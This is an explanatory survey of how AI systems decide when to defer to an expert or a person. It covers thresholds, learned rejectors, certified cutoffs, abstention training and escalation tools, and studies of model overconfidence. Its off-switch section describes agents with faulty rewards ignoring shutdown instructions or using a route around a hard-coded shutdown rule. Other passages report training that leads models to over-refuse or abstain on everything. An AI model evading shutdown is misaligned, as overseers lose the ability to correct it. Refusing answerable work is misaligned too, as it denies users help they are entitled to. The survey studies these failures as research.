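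Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that deferring when the first model's true chance of being right falls below a threshold is as good as the best rule if ranking cases by that chance gives the same order as ranking them by the first model's advantage over the second. That happens when the second model is equally reliable on everything. It can also happen when the second model is less accurate on hard cases, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the first model's. If the larger model were right on 80% of the unreadable receipts, deferring would raise accuracy by 25 points on those, 25 on complicated policies and 2 on routine requests, and a cutoff of 0.80 would be the best rule.

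They tested three settings in which the orders differ, all with image classifiers. In the first, a small general model could defer to a larger one that had been trained on every dog picture in the training data but few other pictures. A confidence threshold sent the larger model pictures of other things. In the second, some classes had random labels, which neither model could predict, and the threshold deferred on those classes anyway. In the third, most classes were rare in the training data but not in the test data, and the larger model did better on the rare ones. Learned rules did better than the threshold in all three settings. When the second model was general-purpose and the data were clean, the threshold was highly competitive with the learned rules.

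### Training a rejector for a fixed model

In *Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan et al. (2022) train a deferral function on top of a finished model to predict when the model's chance of error exceeds the penalty for deferring to the expert. They do this because the loss functions used in joint training can cause underfitting when that penalty is high.

Jitkrittum and colleagues compare three training targets. The first is the difference in correctness: 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The second is the difference between the probabilities the two models assigned to the correct answer. The third is the second model's confidence, and the rule subtracts the first model's confidence from its prediction of this. The trained rule takes only the first model's output as input, because it is meant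 to avoid unnecessary calls to the second model.

In the refund example, the first target averages 0.25 on complicated policies, 0.02 on routine requests and 0 on unreadable receipts, so a cutoff of 0.10 correctly selects only the complicated policies. The rule could do this using only the agent's confidence, by calling when confidence is between 0.60 and 0.80 and leaving everything below that range with the agent.

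When the two models do equally well on a case, the rule's decision doesn't change the loss. When there is one expert and no penalty for asking it, *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) uses this to reduce the problem to ordinary classification on the cases that only one of the two gets right. There may be few such cases to learn from. If the larger model is right wherever the agent is, the 100 refund requests contain only six, five involving complicated policies and one routine.

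With so few informative cases, a rule can fit noise. When Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained their dog specialist on 8% of the non-dog pictures, its mistakes became harder to predict, and the rule trained on the first target overfitted, even though the rule's network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units. If the second model's errors are unpredictable, a learned rule ends up with a constant estimate of that model's accuracy, so it behaves like a confidence threshold and gains nothing over one.

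### Changing the deferral rate later

Many two-stage losses include the price of asking, and a change in price can then require new training. One such loss, for a rejector score r that defers when r is positive, is

[cost of the model's answer] × log(1 + e^(−r)) + [cost of asking] × log(1 + e^r).

On complicated policies, the agent's average cost is 0.30, in units of one mistake. The larger model's is 0.15, made up of 0.05 for its mistakes and 0.10 for the call. The best score r is log(0.30/0.15) = log 2, so the rule defers. A second group, where the agent's cost is 0.20 and the larger model's is 0.10, would get the same score. If the price of a call rose by 0.12, deferring would still be better in the first group (0.27 against 0.30) but not in the second (0.22 against 0.20). No single cutoff on r could then give the right decision for both groups, because the score depends only on the ratio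 of the two original costs.

Soen and colleagues designed their density-ratio losses so that developers could change the deferral rate without full retraining. They give each past case a weight of e^(−loss/γ), where γ is a constant called the temperature, so cases that the model handles well count for more. The reweighted data form the model's "ideal distribution", and they build one for the expert in the same way. The rule defers a case when the case's weight under the model's distribution is small relative to its weight under the expert's.

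With a loss of 1 for a mistake and γ = 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of 0.135. On complicated policies, the agent's average weight is 0.74 and the larger model's is 0.96, so the ratio of the agent's weight to the larger model's is 0.77. The ratio is 0.99 for routine requests and 1 for unreadable receipts, so the rule sends cases with complicated policies to the larger model first.

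Computing these ratios for a new case would require knowing the true probabilities and calling the expert, so Soen and colleagues train a small scorer to tell the two weighted versions of the data apart and use its score in place of the ratio. To defer 20% of cases, a developer scores a validation set and sets the cutoff so that 20% of the scores fall below it. The developer can change the deferral rate by moving the cutoff, but has to train a new scorer to change the temperature.

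The theory covers only part of this practice. Soen and colleagues prove consistency for one penalty on asking at a time, each with its own cutoff, and their exact result needs different temperatures for the model and the expert whenever that penalty is above zero. Their main experiments, however, used equal temperatures and moved the cutoff freely. One version of the ratio depends only on the difference in expected loss, so moving the cutoff would be enough to handle any penalty, but this version is hard to estimate from data with one label per case. In principle, Jitkrittum and colleagues' first target already has this property, since a rule trained on it directly estimates the gain from asking.

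In tests on CIFAR-100 and medical images, with 11 runs per setting, all the methods performed similarly on most of the clean data. On data with noisy labels, rare classes or specialist experts, the density-ratio method came first or second. It generally beat both confidence thresholds and the 2023 two-stage loss, although the two-stage loss did well on one tissue-image dataset at deferral rates below about 30%. The rule trained on differences in correctness performed best in two of the corrupted settings and failed badly in a third. Developers who don't know what problems their data will have may prefer the density-ratio method because its results were more consistent. However, these tests used small image networks, and language models may behave differently.

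### Do selection heads add anything?

A selection head is an extra output, trained along with a classifier, that decides whether to accept the classifier's answer. SelectiveNet, from 2019, is a well-known example. In 2023, Feng and colleagues argued that the reported gains came from the training, which had produced a better classifier, and that the classifier's own scores selected better than the head did. Jitkrittum and colleagues likewise noted that confidence thresholds often work as well as more complex changes to training. The similar results on clean data in 2026 are consistent with this.

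If Feng and colleagues are right, developers who cannot retrain a model cannot get the main benefit of a selection head, and any rejector they add has to outperform a confidence threshold. But their argument concerns the choice between answering and abstaining, where there is no expert to model. When the expert is a specialist, the head or rejector can contribute information that the classifier's scores do not contain.

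### Certified thresholds

A cutoff that gives a 5% error rate on test data may do worse in use, especially if the developer tried many cutoffs and kept the best. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, attaches a statistical guarantee to the cutoff. The study covers 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, on school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The procedure has four steps:

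1. The model answers 200 questions with known answers and states a confidence from 0 to 100 each time.
2. Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction, turns these numbers into probabilities that match how often the model was right.
3. For each possible cutoff, the Clopper–Pearson formula takes the number of answers above it and the number of mistakes among them, and returns an upper limit on the true error rate.
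4. The system uses the lowest cutoff whose limit is within the risk budget. If there is none, it defers everything.

The formula gives the highest true error rate compatible with the observed number of mistakes. If a model makes 5 mistakes in 100 answers above a cutoff, the true rate is at most 10.2% with 95% confidence, so an observed rate of 5% is not enough to meet a budget of 10%. This assumes that the developer chose the cutoff in advance. A developer who chooses among 20 cutoffs must divide the 5% chance of being wrong by 20, which raises the limit to about 14.4%. Meeting a 10% budget then takes at least 57 answers above the cutoff, even with no mistakes.

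Shen tested 22 pairs of model and question set. With a budget of 20%, three passed:

| Model and questions | Share answered | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

None passed at a 10% error budget. The procedure is conservative. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC test questions correctly with no cutoff, well within a 20% error budget, yet the procedure did not certify it. A larger calibration set would help in such cases, but it would help less for models whose stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.47 and 0.66 throughout.

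Platt scaling lets an operator read a confidence of 0.9 as "right about 90% of the time". It adds nothing to the guarantee because, like the rescaling described earlier, it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, and so also the sets of answers that a cutoff can keep. Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, can't make the weakest models' confidences match their accuracy. Some of these models were right less than half the time with confidences near 1, and temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above one half to below it.

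The certificate bounds the average error rate on the questions the model keeps, and it assumes that future questions come from the same source as the 200. It does not cover the expert's mistakes. Each certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a developer who tests 22 pairs and deploys whatever passes runs a higher overall risk. The study is limited to multiple-choice questions and one compressed version of each model. The test questions also need checking, because in the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions until Shen shuffled the options. Without the shuffling, a model that always chose the first option would have passed.

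Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee, that the set of answers it returns will contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A refund agent could act whenever the set has one answer and defer when it has both "refund" and "refuse". But the 90% is an average over all requests, including the deferred ones. If 50 of 100 requests get both answers, those sets always contain the right one, so all 10 misses the guarantee allows can fall among the other 50, and the agent would be wrong on 20% of the requests it decides itself.

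### What to refit after an update

| What changes | Confidence threshold | Learned rejector | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting model | Recalibrate and reset | Retrain on the new model's outputs and mistakes | Repeat |
| The expert | Reset | Retrain on the new expert's decisions | Still valid, since it covers only what the model keeps |
| The price of asking | Move the cutoff | Move the cutoff if the score estimates the gain from asking, otherwise retrain | Unaffected, since the risk budget sets the cutoff |
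| The kind of request | Recalibrate and reset | Collect new cases and retrain | Void until repeated |

When the acting model is updated, the developer can run the new version on the saved requests and reuse the right answers and the expert's recorded decisions, which were the expensive part to collect. Keeping the old version's threshold is risky, because the relationship between confidence and accuracy can differ between models. In Shen's tests, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.157 with one temperature fitted for all models and tasks, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each model on each task.

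Cutoffs also transferred badly between tasks. With cutoffs chosen on ARC for a 20% error rate, all five models tested exceeded that rate on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. These comparisons are between different models and tasks, and successive versions of one model may differ less. But rewording the prompt alone moved accuracy by up to four points in the three models that Shen retested, which is enough to push an error rate already near the limit over it.

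## How does a model judge for itself when to defer?

A model that judges for itself when to defer has to estimate the chance that its decision is right and weigh the risk of an error against the burden of asking, as a separate deferral rule would otherwise do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ in how readily they escalate, even within one model family, and they advise measuring this before deployment.

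### Getting an estimate out of the model

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The refund agent's instructions can tell it to state, as a percentage, how likely its decision is to be right, and to pass the request to the clerk if the figure is below 87.5%. But the model might write 80% and issue the refund anyway.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied two other estimates in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. For P(True), the model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it that answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". If the agent proposes a refund and then gives "(A)" a probability of 0.80, its P(True) is 0.80. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples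 mostly improved calibration and did less to help rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and long maths solutions than for short answers.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, before it answers, of the probability that it knows the answer. To train the model to make this estimate, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". An extra output of the network learned to predict the label. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% when given only an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, and 78% when the prompt also included the relevant Wikipedia article.

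P(IK) transferred unevenly to new kinds of task. When it was trained on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on a story-completion test. Also training it on the Python and story tasks raised those scores to 0.881 and 0.853. A refund agent that learned to estimate its accuracy on electronics could likewise misjudge its accuracy on clothing.

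A system can estimate an agent's certainty without additional training by running it ten times on the same request and measuring how much the answers vary. If nine runs produce "refund" and one produces "refuse", the entropy of the answers is 0.33. If they split evenly, it is 0.69, the maximum for two options. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* describes semantic entropy, which first groups answers by meaning, so that "issue the refund" and "pay the customer back" count as the same answer. The method requires ten runs per request, and an agent that makes the same mistake every time appears certain.

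### "I don't know" and the escalation tool

These methods all produce a number, and somebody still has to decide what to do with it. Deferral can instead be one of the model's possible responses. A refund agent trained to say "I don't know" would say so when it couldn't read a receipt, and the shop's software would send the request to the clerk. An agent with an escalation tool would call a function instead, and could describe the problem in the call.

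Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested eight models on 102 software repair tasks, with and without a tool called escalate_to_human. They introduced faults into the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. Without the tool, models could still end a run by reporting that their work was unverified. On faults that only outside help could fix, the tool cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget of 80 steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. In both conditions, the models had enough evidence to know they were stuck after about 7.5 steps, so the tool changed what they did with the evidence, not how quickly they found it.

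The effect depended heavily on the model. Kimi K2.5 filed a request for help in 82.0% of the runs with such faults, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder in 19.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra asked too early in nine runs, giving up on a fault that would have cleared after another try. The tool came with instructions on when to use it, so the experiment cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions. A wrong decision about a refund, unlike a read-only folder, usually doesn't produce an error message.

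For the reluctant Qwen model, Chen and colleagues added an external monitor that recognised patterns of failure and inserted a reminder to review what work was still possible. The model then escalated faults that needed outside help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%. This is the reverse of a confidence threshold, because external code provides the signal and the model makes the decision.

### Training a model to abstain

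Supervised fine-tuning can train a model to say "I don't know" from examples. *R-Tuning* (2023) is the standard method, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes its two stages. The developer first runs the model on questions with known answers to find the ones it gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to respond "I don't know" to those. Models trained this way were much more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything, although skipping hard questions will raise that figure for any model.

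The recipe can also cause over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. Suppose ten refund requests look almost identical to the agent, and it gets seven right. Training then teaches it to answer those seven and to say "I don't know" to the other three. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies such conflicting labels on similar questions as a cause of over-refusal.

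Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of target answers. If the reward only distinguishes right answers from everything else, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) found that such a reward drove abstention to nearly zero, while a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved it. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should abstain when p is below 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) objects to this fixed cutoff and varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on each question, from 1 if all its attempts fail to −1 if they all succeed. By the same arithmetic, though, the model should still abstain when p is below 0.5, and only the strength of the incentive to answer or abstain changes.

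Raising the penalty for a wrong answer raises the cutoff. With a penalty of λ, answering is better than abstaining when p is above λ/(1 + λ). Compared with asking the clerk, a correct refund saves the shop 5 and a wrong one loses it 35, so λ should be 35/5 = 7 and the cutoff is 7/8 = 0.875, the same as Chow's threshold. A developer can also reward abstention directly. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can stop partway through its reasoning by emitting a special token. Doing so earns a fixed reward, and the size of that reward controls how often the model stops. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

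### How training can end in always abstaining

The formula gives the best policy for a reward, but training may not find that policy. Suppose the refund agent is right on 80% of requests. With a penalty of 7, deciding every request gives an average reward of 0.80 − 0.20 × 7 = −0.60, and abstaining on every request gives 0. The best policy is to decide the requests where p is above 0.875 and abstain on the rest. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, training drifts towards abstaining on everything instead.

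Let s be the probability that the model answers. Each training update to the score that determines s is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when s is 0.01. Because all requests share some of the model's parameters, losses on hard requests also lower s on easy ones. Once the model answers almost nothing, the updates are too small for it to start answering easy requests again within a reasonable time. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour (the KL penalty), but the updates from this penalty shrink by the same factor. The average reward still rises from −0.60 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

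GRPO, a common training algorithm, adds another problem because it samples a group of responses to each question and rescales their rewards by the spread within the group. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's rescaled reward is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty for wrong answers. Once answers are this rare, the cutoff is effectively 0.5 instead of 0.875.

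In an experiment by Che and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model began answering again much later. The theorems cover simplified models, and the researchers say that their proof for whole text sequences does not cover an ordinary transformer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a less abrupt pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering most problems, including most of those where its earlier success rate was too low to make answering worthwhile. At four times that penalty, it abstained even on problems that it had always solved. Just above the critical value, where answering was worthwhile only above a success rate of about 0.75, it abstained on only 11% of the problems that it had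 solved in at most five of eight attempts. That low rate may partly reflect the model's improvement at maths during training.

Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and attach a confidence c, for which it receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right on 80% of a type of question, reporting 0.80 earns the highest average reward, and the incentive to move towards 0.80 remains even when c is low. The operator then applies the cutoff during use. In their tests this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together, but the model no longer decides for itself when to defer.

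### Escalating partway through an answer

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* gives the best-developed theory of when a model should hand over its work. In its Bayesian framework, a small "junior" model generates an answer step by step while the system updates its belief B that the finished answer will be right. When B is too low, a larger "senior" model takes over.

The system updates B through its log-odds, log(B/(1 − B)). At each step it observes a signal, such as how uncertain the junior was about its next word, and divides how common that signal is in successful runs by how common it is in failed ones. It then adds the logarithm of this ratio to the log-odds. If B starts at 0.60, the log-odds are 0.41. A signal three times as common in failed runs adds log(1/3) = −1.10, which lowers the log-odds to −0.69 and B to 0.33.

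At the last step, the system should escalate when B is below the threshold given earlier for an expert who sometimes errs,

q − γ/L,

where q is the probability that the senior is right, γ the cost of escalating and L the cost of a wrong answer.

With q = 0.95, γ = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. At B = 0.80, the average loss is 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 for keeping the answer and 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 for escalating. At B = 0.90, the average loss for keeping the answer falls to 1.0, which is below the 1.5 for escalating.

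Before the last step, escalating early saves the computation needed to finish the answer, but waiting yields more evidence, which may make escalation unnecessary. The paper proves that the best policy is still a threshold on B at each step, though the thresholds can rise or fall over time. In a simulation with a final threshold of 0.75, the best thresholds before the last step were between 0.02 and 0.08. A simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting escalated 62% of questions at the first step and had lower accuracy than the best policy (93.4% against 96.0%) at a higher cost.

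These thresholds assume that B is correct. If the system uses an estimate of B and compares only escalating now with finishing the answer, the extra cost at the break-even threshold is at most L times the average error in B. With L = 10 and an average error of 0.05, the extra cost is at most 0.5, half the cost of an escalation. The paper concludes that developers should improve the belief before refining the decision rule. When the simulation made 30% of the failing runs look like successes, the system escalated less often and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

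A calibrated belief can still be uninformative, like the earlier score of 0.80 for every refund request. The error in the bound measures how far a belief is from the best one the signals allow, so the paper recommends the Brier score (the average squared error of the stated probabilities) over the usual calibration error. The bound does not cover mistakes that remain even with that best belief.

The author tested the idea on two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and 257 short programming tasks. The junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. Both failed on 43 tasks, so no deferral rule could have exceeded 83.3%. The paper had set out three predictions in advance:

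- *Escalating midway should beat the alternatives at equal cost.* It reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than a rule that let the junior finish before deciding. The prediction also named a router that chooses a model before generation starts, which the test did not include. The comparison counts a token from the larger model the same as one from the smaller, although it takes several times as much computation.
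- *The belief should become more discriminating as the answer grows.* Its AUROC rose almost steadily, from 0.51 to 0.76.
- *The advantage over other methods should shrink as calibration gets worse.* The author did not test this on real models, so it is neither confirmed nor refuted.

The test used one constant threshold, so it did not examine the changing thresholds that the theory recommends. It also covered only one pair of models and one set of tasks.

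The junior does not decide when to escalate, although the paper calls its method self-escalation. A logistic regression, fitted to runs with known outcomes, turns the junior's word probabilities into B, and code compares B with the threshold. This makes it a mixed design, like a threshold on stated confidence. The paper argues that the split is practical because the developer can recalculate the thresholds without retraining anything when prices change, and because people can monitor B.

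### When an uncertain agent gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a guarantee about an agent's own choice to defer. In its model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but does not know exactly what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

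Suppose a customer returns a lamp two weeks after the deadline. The refund agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the shop's owner would want to make an exception, in which case the refund would be worth 10 to her in goodwill. Otherwise it would cost her 30. Issuing the refund is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and refusing is worth 0. If the agent asks, the owner allows the refund only when she wants it, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

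Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for her, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The agent needs no instruction or threshold to defer, because the person's answer gives it useful information about what it is trying to maximise.

### Where the guarantee fails

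The result depends on the owner's reliability and the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever answer is right.

| Agent's estimate that she wants the refund | Owner | Acting | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | never errs | 2 | 8 |
| 80% | errs 10% of the time | 2 | 6.6 |
| 98% | never errs | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 98% | errs 10% of the time | 9.2 | 8.8 |

An agent that is 98% sure it is right acts without asking an owner who sometimes errs. If the true chance is 80%, acting has an expected value of 2, while asking would have had 6.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers cannot simply make agents as uncertain as possible. Ignoring the person can also be right, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should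 not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different version of the game, where an agent must be uncertain to defer to a person who reasons imperfectly.

The theorem also assumes that answering does not itself reduce the owner's payoff. If it reduced the payoff by 1, asking would be worth 8.8 to the agent that is 98% sure, even with an owner who never errs, so the agent would act without asking.

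Private information can make acting better than deferring, even when the person is perfectly rational and asking has no downside. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent with a script for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the agent knows which version the script was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

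| | Script for 1.0 | Script for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user cannot tell which script it has, so her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs the script for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other, the average rises to 7/4, because she then knows which script it has when it asks. The problem disappears if the agent can tell her everything it has observed, since she can then make every decision. But giving the agent less information, or the user more, can make the agent defer less.

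The most serious objection, made in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the theorem presupposes an agent that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and building one is itself an unsolved problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of the attempt going slightly wrong, in which a programming error leaves a 10% chance that the agent's reward function has the wrong sign. In half of those cases, the action the agent prefers lowers the person's utility by 50, and the agent ignores her instruction to shut down because its faulty function rates the action highly. This lowers her utility by 2.5 on average, which is more than she can gain in the other cases, whatever instructions she gives.

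Carey then replaces the agent's judgement with a hard-coded rule that shuts it down whenever the person says so. The person can now get an average gain of 0.9, even though the reward function is as likely to be faulty as before. But when he gives the agent a way to avoid the state in which the shutdown rule applies, an agent with a faulty reward function uses it, and the expected loss returns.

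## How accurately do models predict their own failures?

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for help needs some ability to predict when it will fail. An external rule that uses the agent's stated confidence depends on the same ability. Researchers test it by asking the agent for its probability of success, running the task and comparing the prediction with the result.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

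In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks that change an average of 107 lines across four files. A separate agent using the same model estimated the chance of success before and after each attempt. It could read and search the code but not run it. It saw only the task and the repository for the first estimate, and also the finished patch for the second.

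| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

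The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All three models' predicted success rates were at least twice their actual rates. Bias towards their own work does not explain the gap, because the Gemini agent rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's.

In all three models, estimates made before the work ranked successes above failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards. None of these differences is statistically significant, but each model had only 22 to 35 successes, too few for the test to detect a small difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task involving a browser setting, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that it could find the exact name of a key. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

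The agent also judged the work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Its average confidence fell from 58% to 37% to 17% for Claude, and from 67% to 63% to 47% for GPT, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet". Average confidence on successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude's estimates even fell slightly further on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A rule that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted successful and failing runs about equally often. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 while its estimates fell.

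Telling the reviewing agent to find problems in the patch, instead of asking whether it was correct, lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. For one patch that failed, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that it was correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer estimated 25% because it noticed that a later step would drop the field the patch added. If the operator had accepted every patch rated 70% or higher, ordinary review would have let through 72% of the failing patches and bug-hunting 45%. Bug-hunting cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

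GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on working patches (11 points) as on failing ones (12), so the new prompt made the model less confident without making it better at spotting failures. Confidence fell further on failing patches than on working ones for Gemini (18 points versus 5) and Claude (16 versus 8). This may be a real improvement, but neither difference is statistically significant.

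### Confidence that is too high and confidence that carries no information

Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling, the two-parameter correction described earlier, to GPT's ordinary reviews. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Bug-hunting had reduced it only to 0.30. Recalibration like this happens outside the model and needs only a record of past estimates and outcomes.

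However, estimates can be calibrated without distinguishing good patches from bad ones, as with the earlier score of 0.80 for every refund request. An estimate of 35% for every GPT task would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.23, which is better than the score of any set of estimates GPT made before or after the work. The same holds for the other two models.

Ten invented refund requests show what recalibration can and can't fix. Agents C and D report the same confidences, and each decides four of the requests correctly. A review costs 5, a wrong decision costs 40, and the clerk is always right.

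| Stated confidence | Was agent C right? | Was agent D right? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | no |
| 0.96 | yes | yes |
| 0.94 | yes | no |
| 0.92 | no | no |
| 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 0.88 | no | no |
| 0.86 | no | yes |
| 0.84 | no | yes |
| 0.82 | no | no |
| 0.80 | no | no |

Both agents have an average confidence of 0.89 and are right 40% of the time, so they are equally overconfident. With the usual cutoff of 0.875, each decides six requests and passes four to the clerk. Agent C makes two mistakes, for a total cost of 100, while Agent D makes four, for a total of 180. Sending everything to the clerk would cost 50.

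Agent C's confidence is too high, but it ranks the requests well, with an AUROC of 0.96. When the cutoff is moved to 0.93, Agent C decides only three requests, all correctly, and the total cost falls to 35. Agent D's AUROC is 0.5. Its most confident decision is wrong, so the total cost is at least 80 with any cutoff that lets it decide anything.

Recalibration leads to the same result. Suppose the shop replaces each confidence with the success rate of similar confidences in its records, using one group above 0.93 and one below. For agent C, the new values are 1.00 and 0.14, so the old cutoff of 0.875 picks out the right three requests. For agent D, they are 0.33 and 0.43, so every request goes to the clerk. This is much better than losing 180, but the shop is paying for an agent that decides nothing.

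In larger samples, a score's highest values can still be reliable even if its AUROC is near 0.5, so an operator should check the error rate above each candidate cutoff before rejecting the score.

The distinction matters for both designs. Under an external policy, an operator with a record of outcomes can correct an agent like C in an afternoon. If the agent itself chooses whether to ask, the operator can only change its instructions or training. An agent like D needs better information about which cases are going wrong, so neither a new cutoff nor a general instruction to be more careful helps.

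### Do models act on their estimates?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, the estimates had no consequences for the agent that made them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also tested what models do with their estimates.

Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families first estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, without attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

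The second experiment offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining was free. Before each decision, the model received the results of the contracts it had already accepted. The researchers chose the problems so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract, or a random selection, earns nothing on average. A contract is worth taking if the chance of success is above 0.5. A model that estimates this chance at 0.80 every time has an estimated gain of $0.60 per contract, so it accepts them all and ends up with about zero.

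GPT-4.1 behaved much like this. Its stated confidence and acceptance rate barely moved over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling which problems it could solve. Being more selective raised its profit because its estimates already ranked the problems better than chance. Like agent C in the refund example, Sonnet 3.5 corrected its own cutoff.

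Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. Each model quite consistently accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above some level, and all were somewhat averse to risk. The bad decisions came from the inflated estimates. If this holds more widely, a developer who wants an agent to ask for help more sensibly should work on its estimates before its decision-making. One limitation is that the researchers turned off hidden reasoning in these two experiments, because a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its "advance" estimate.

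The third experiment allowed reasoning. Ten models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they failed, and by the later steps their AUROC had fallen below its starting value. Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than at the first step, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

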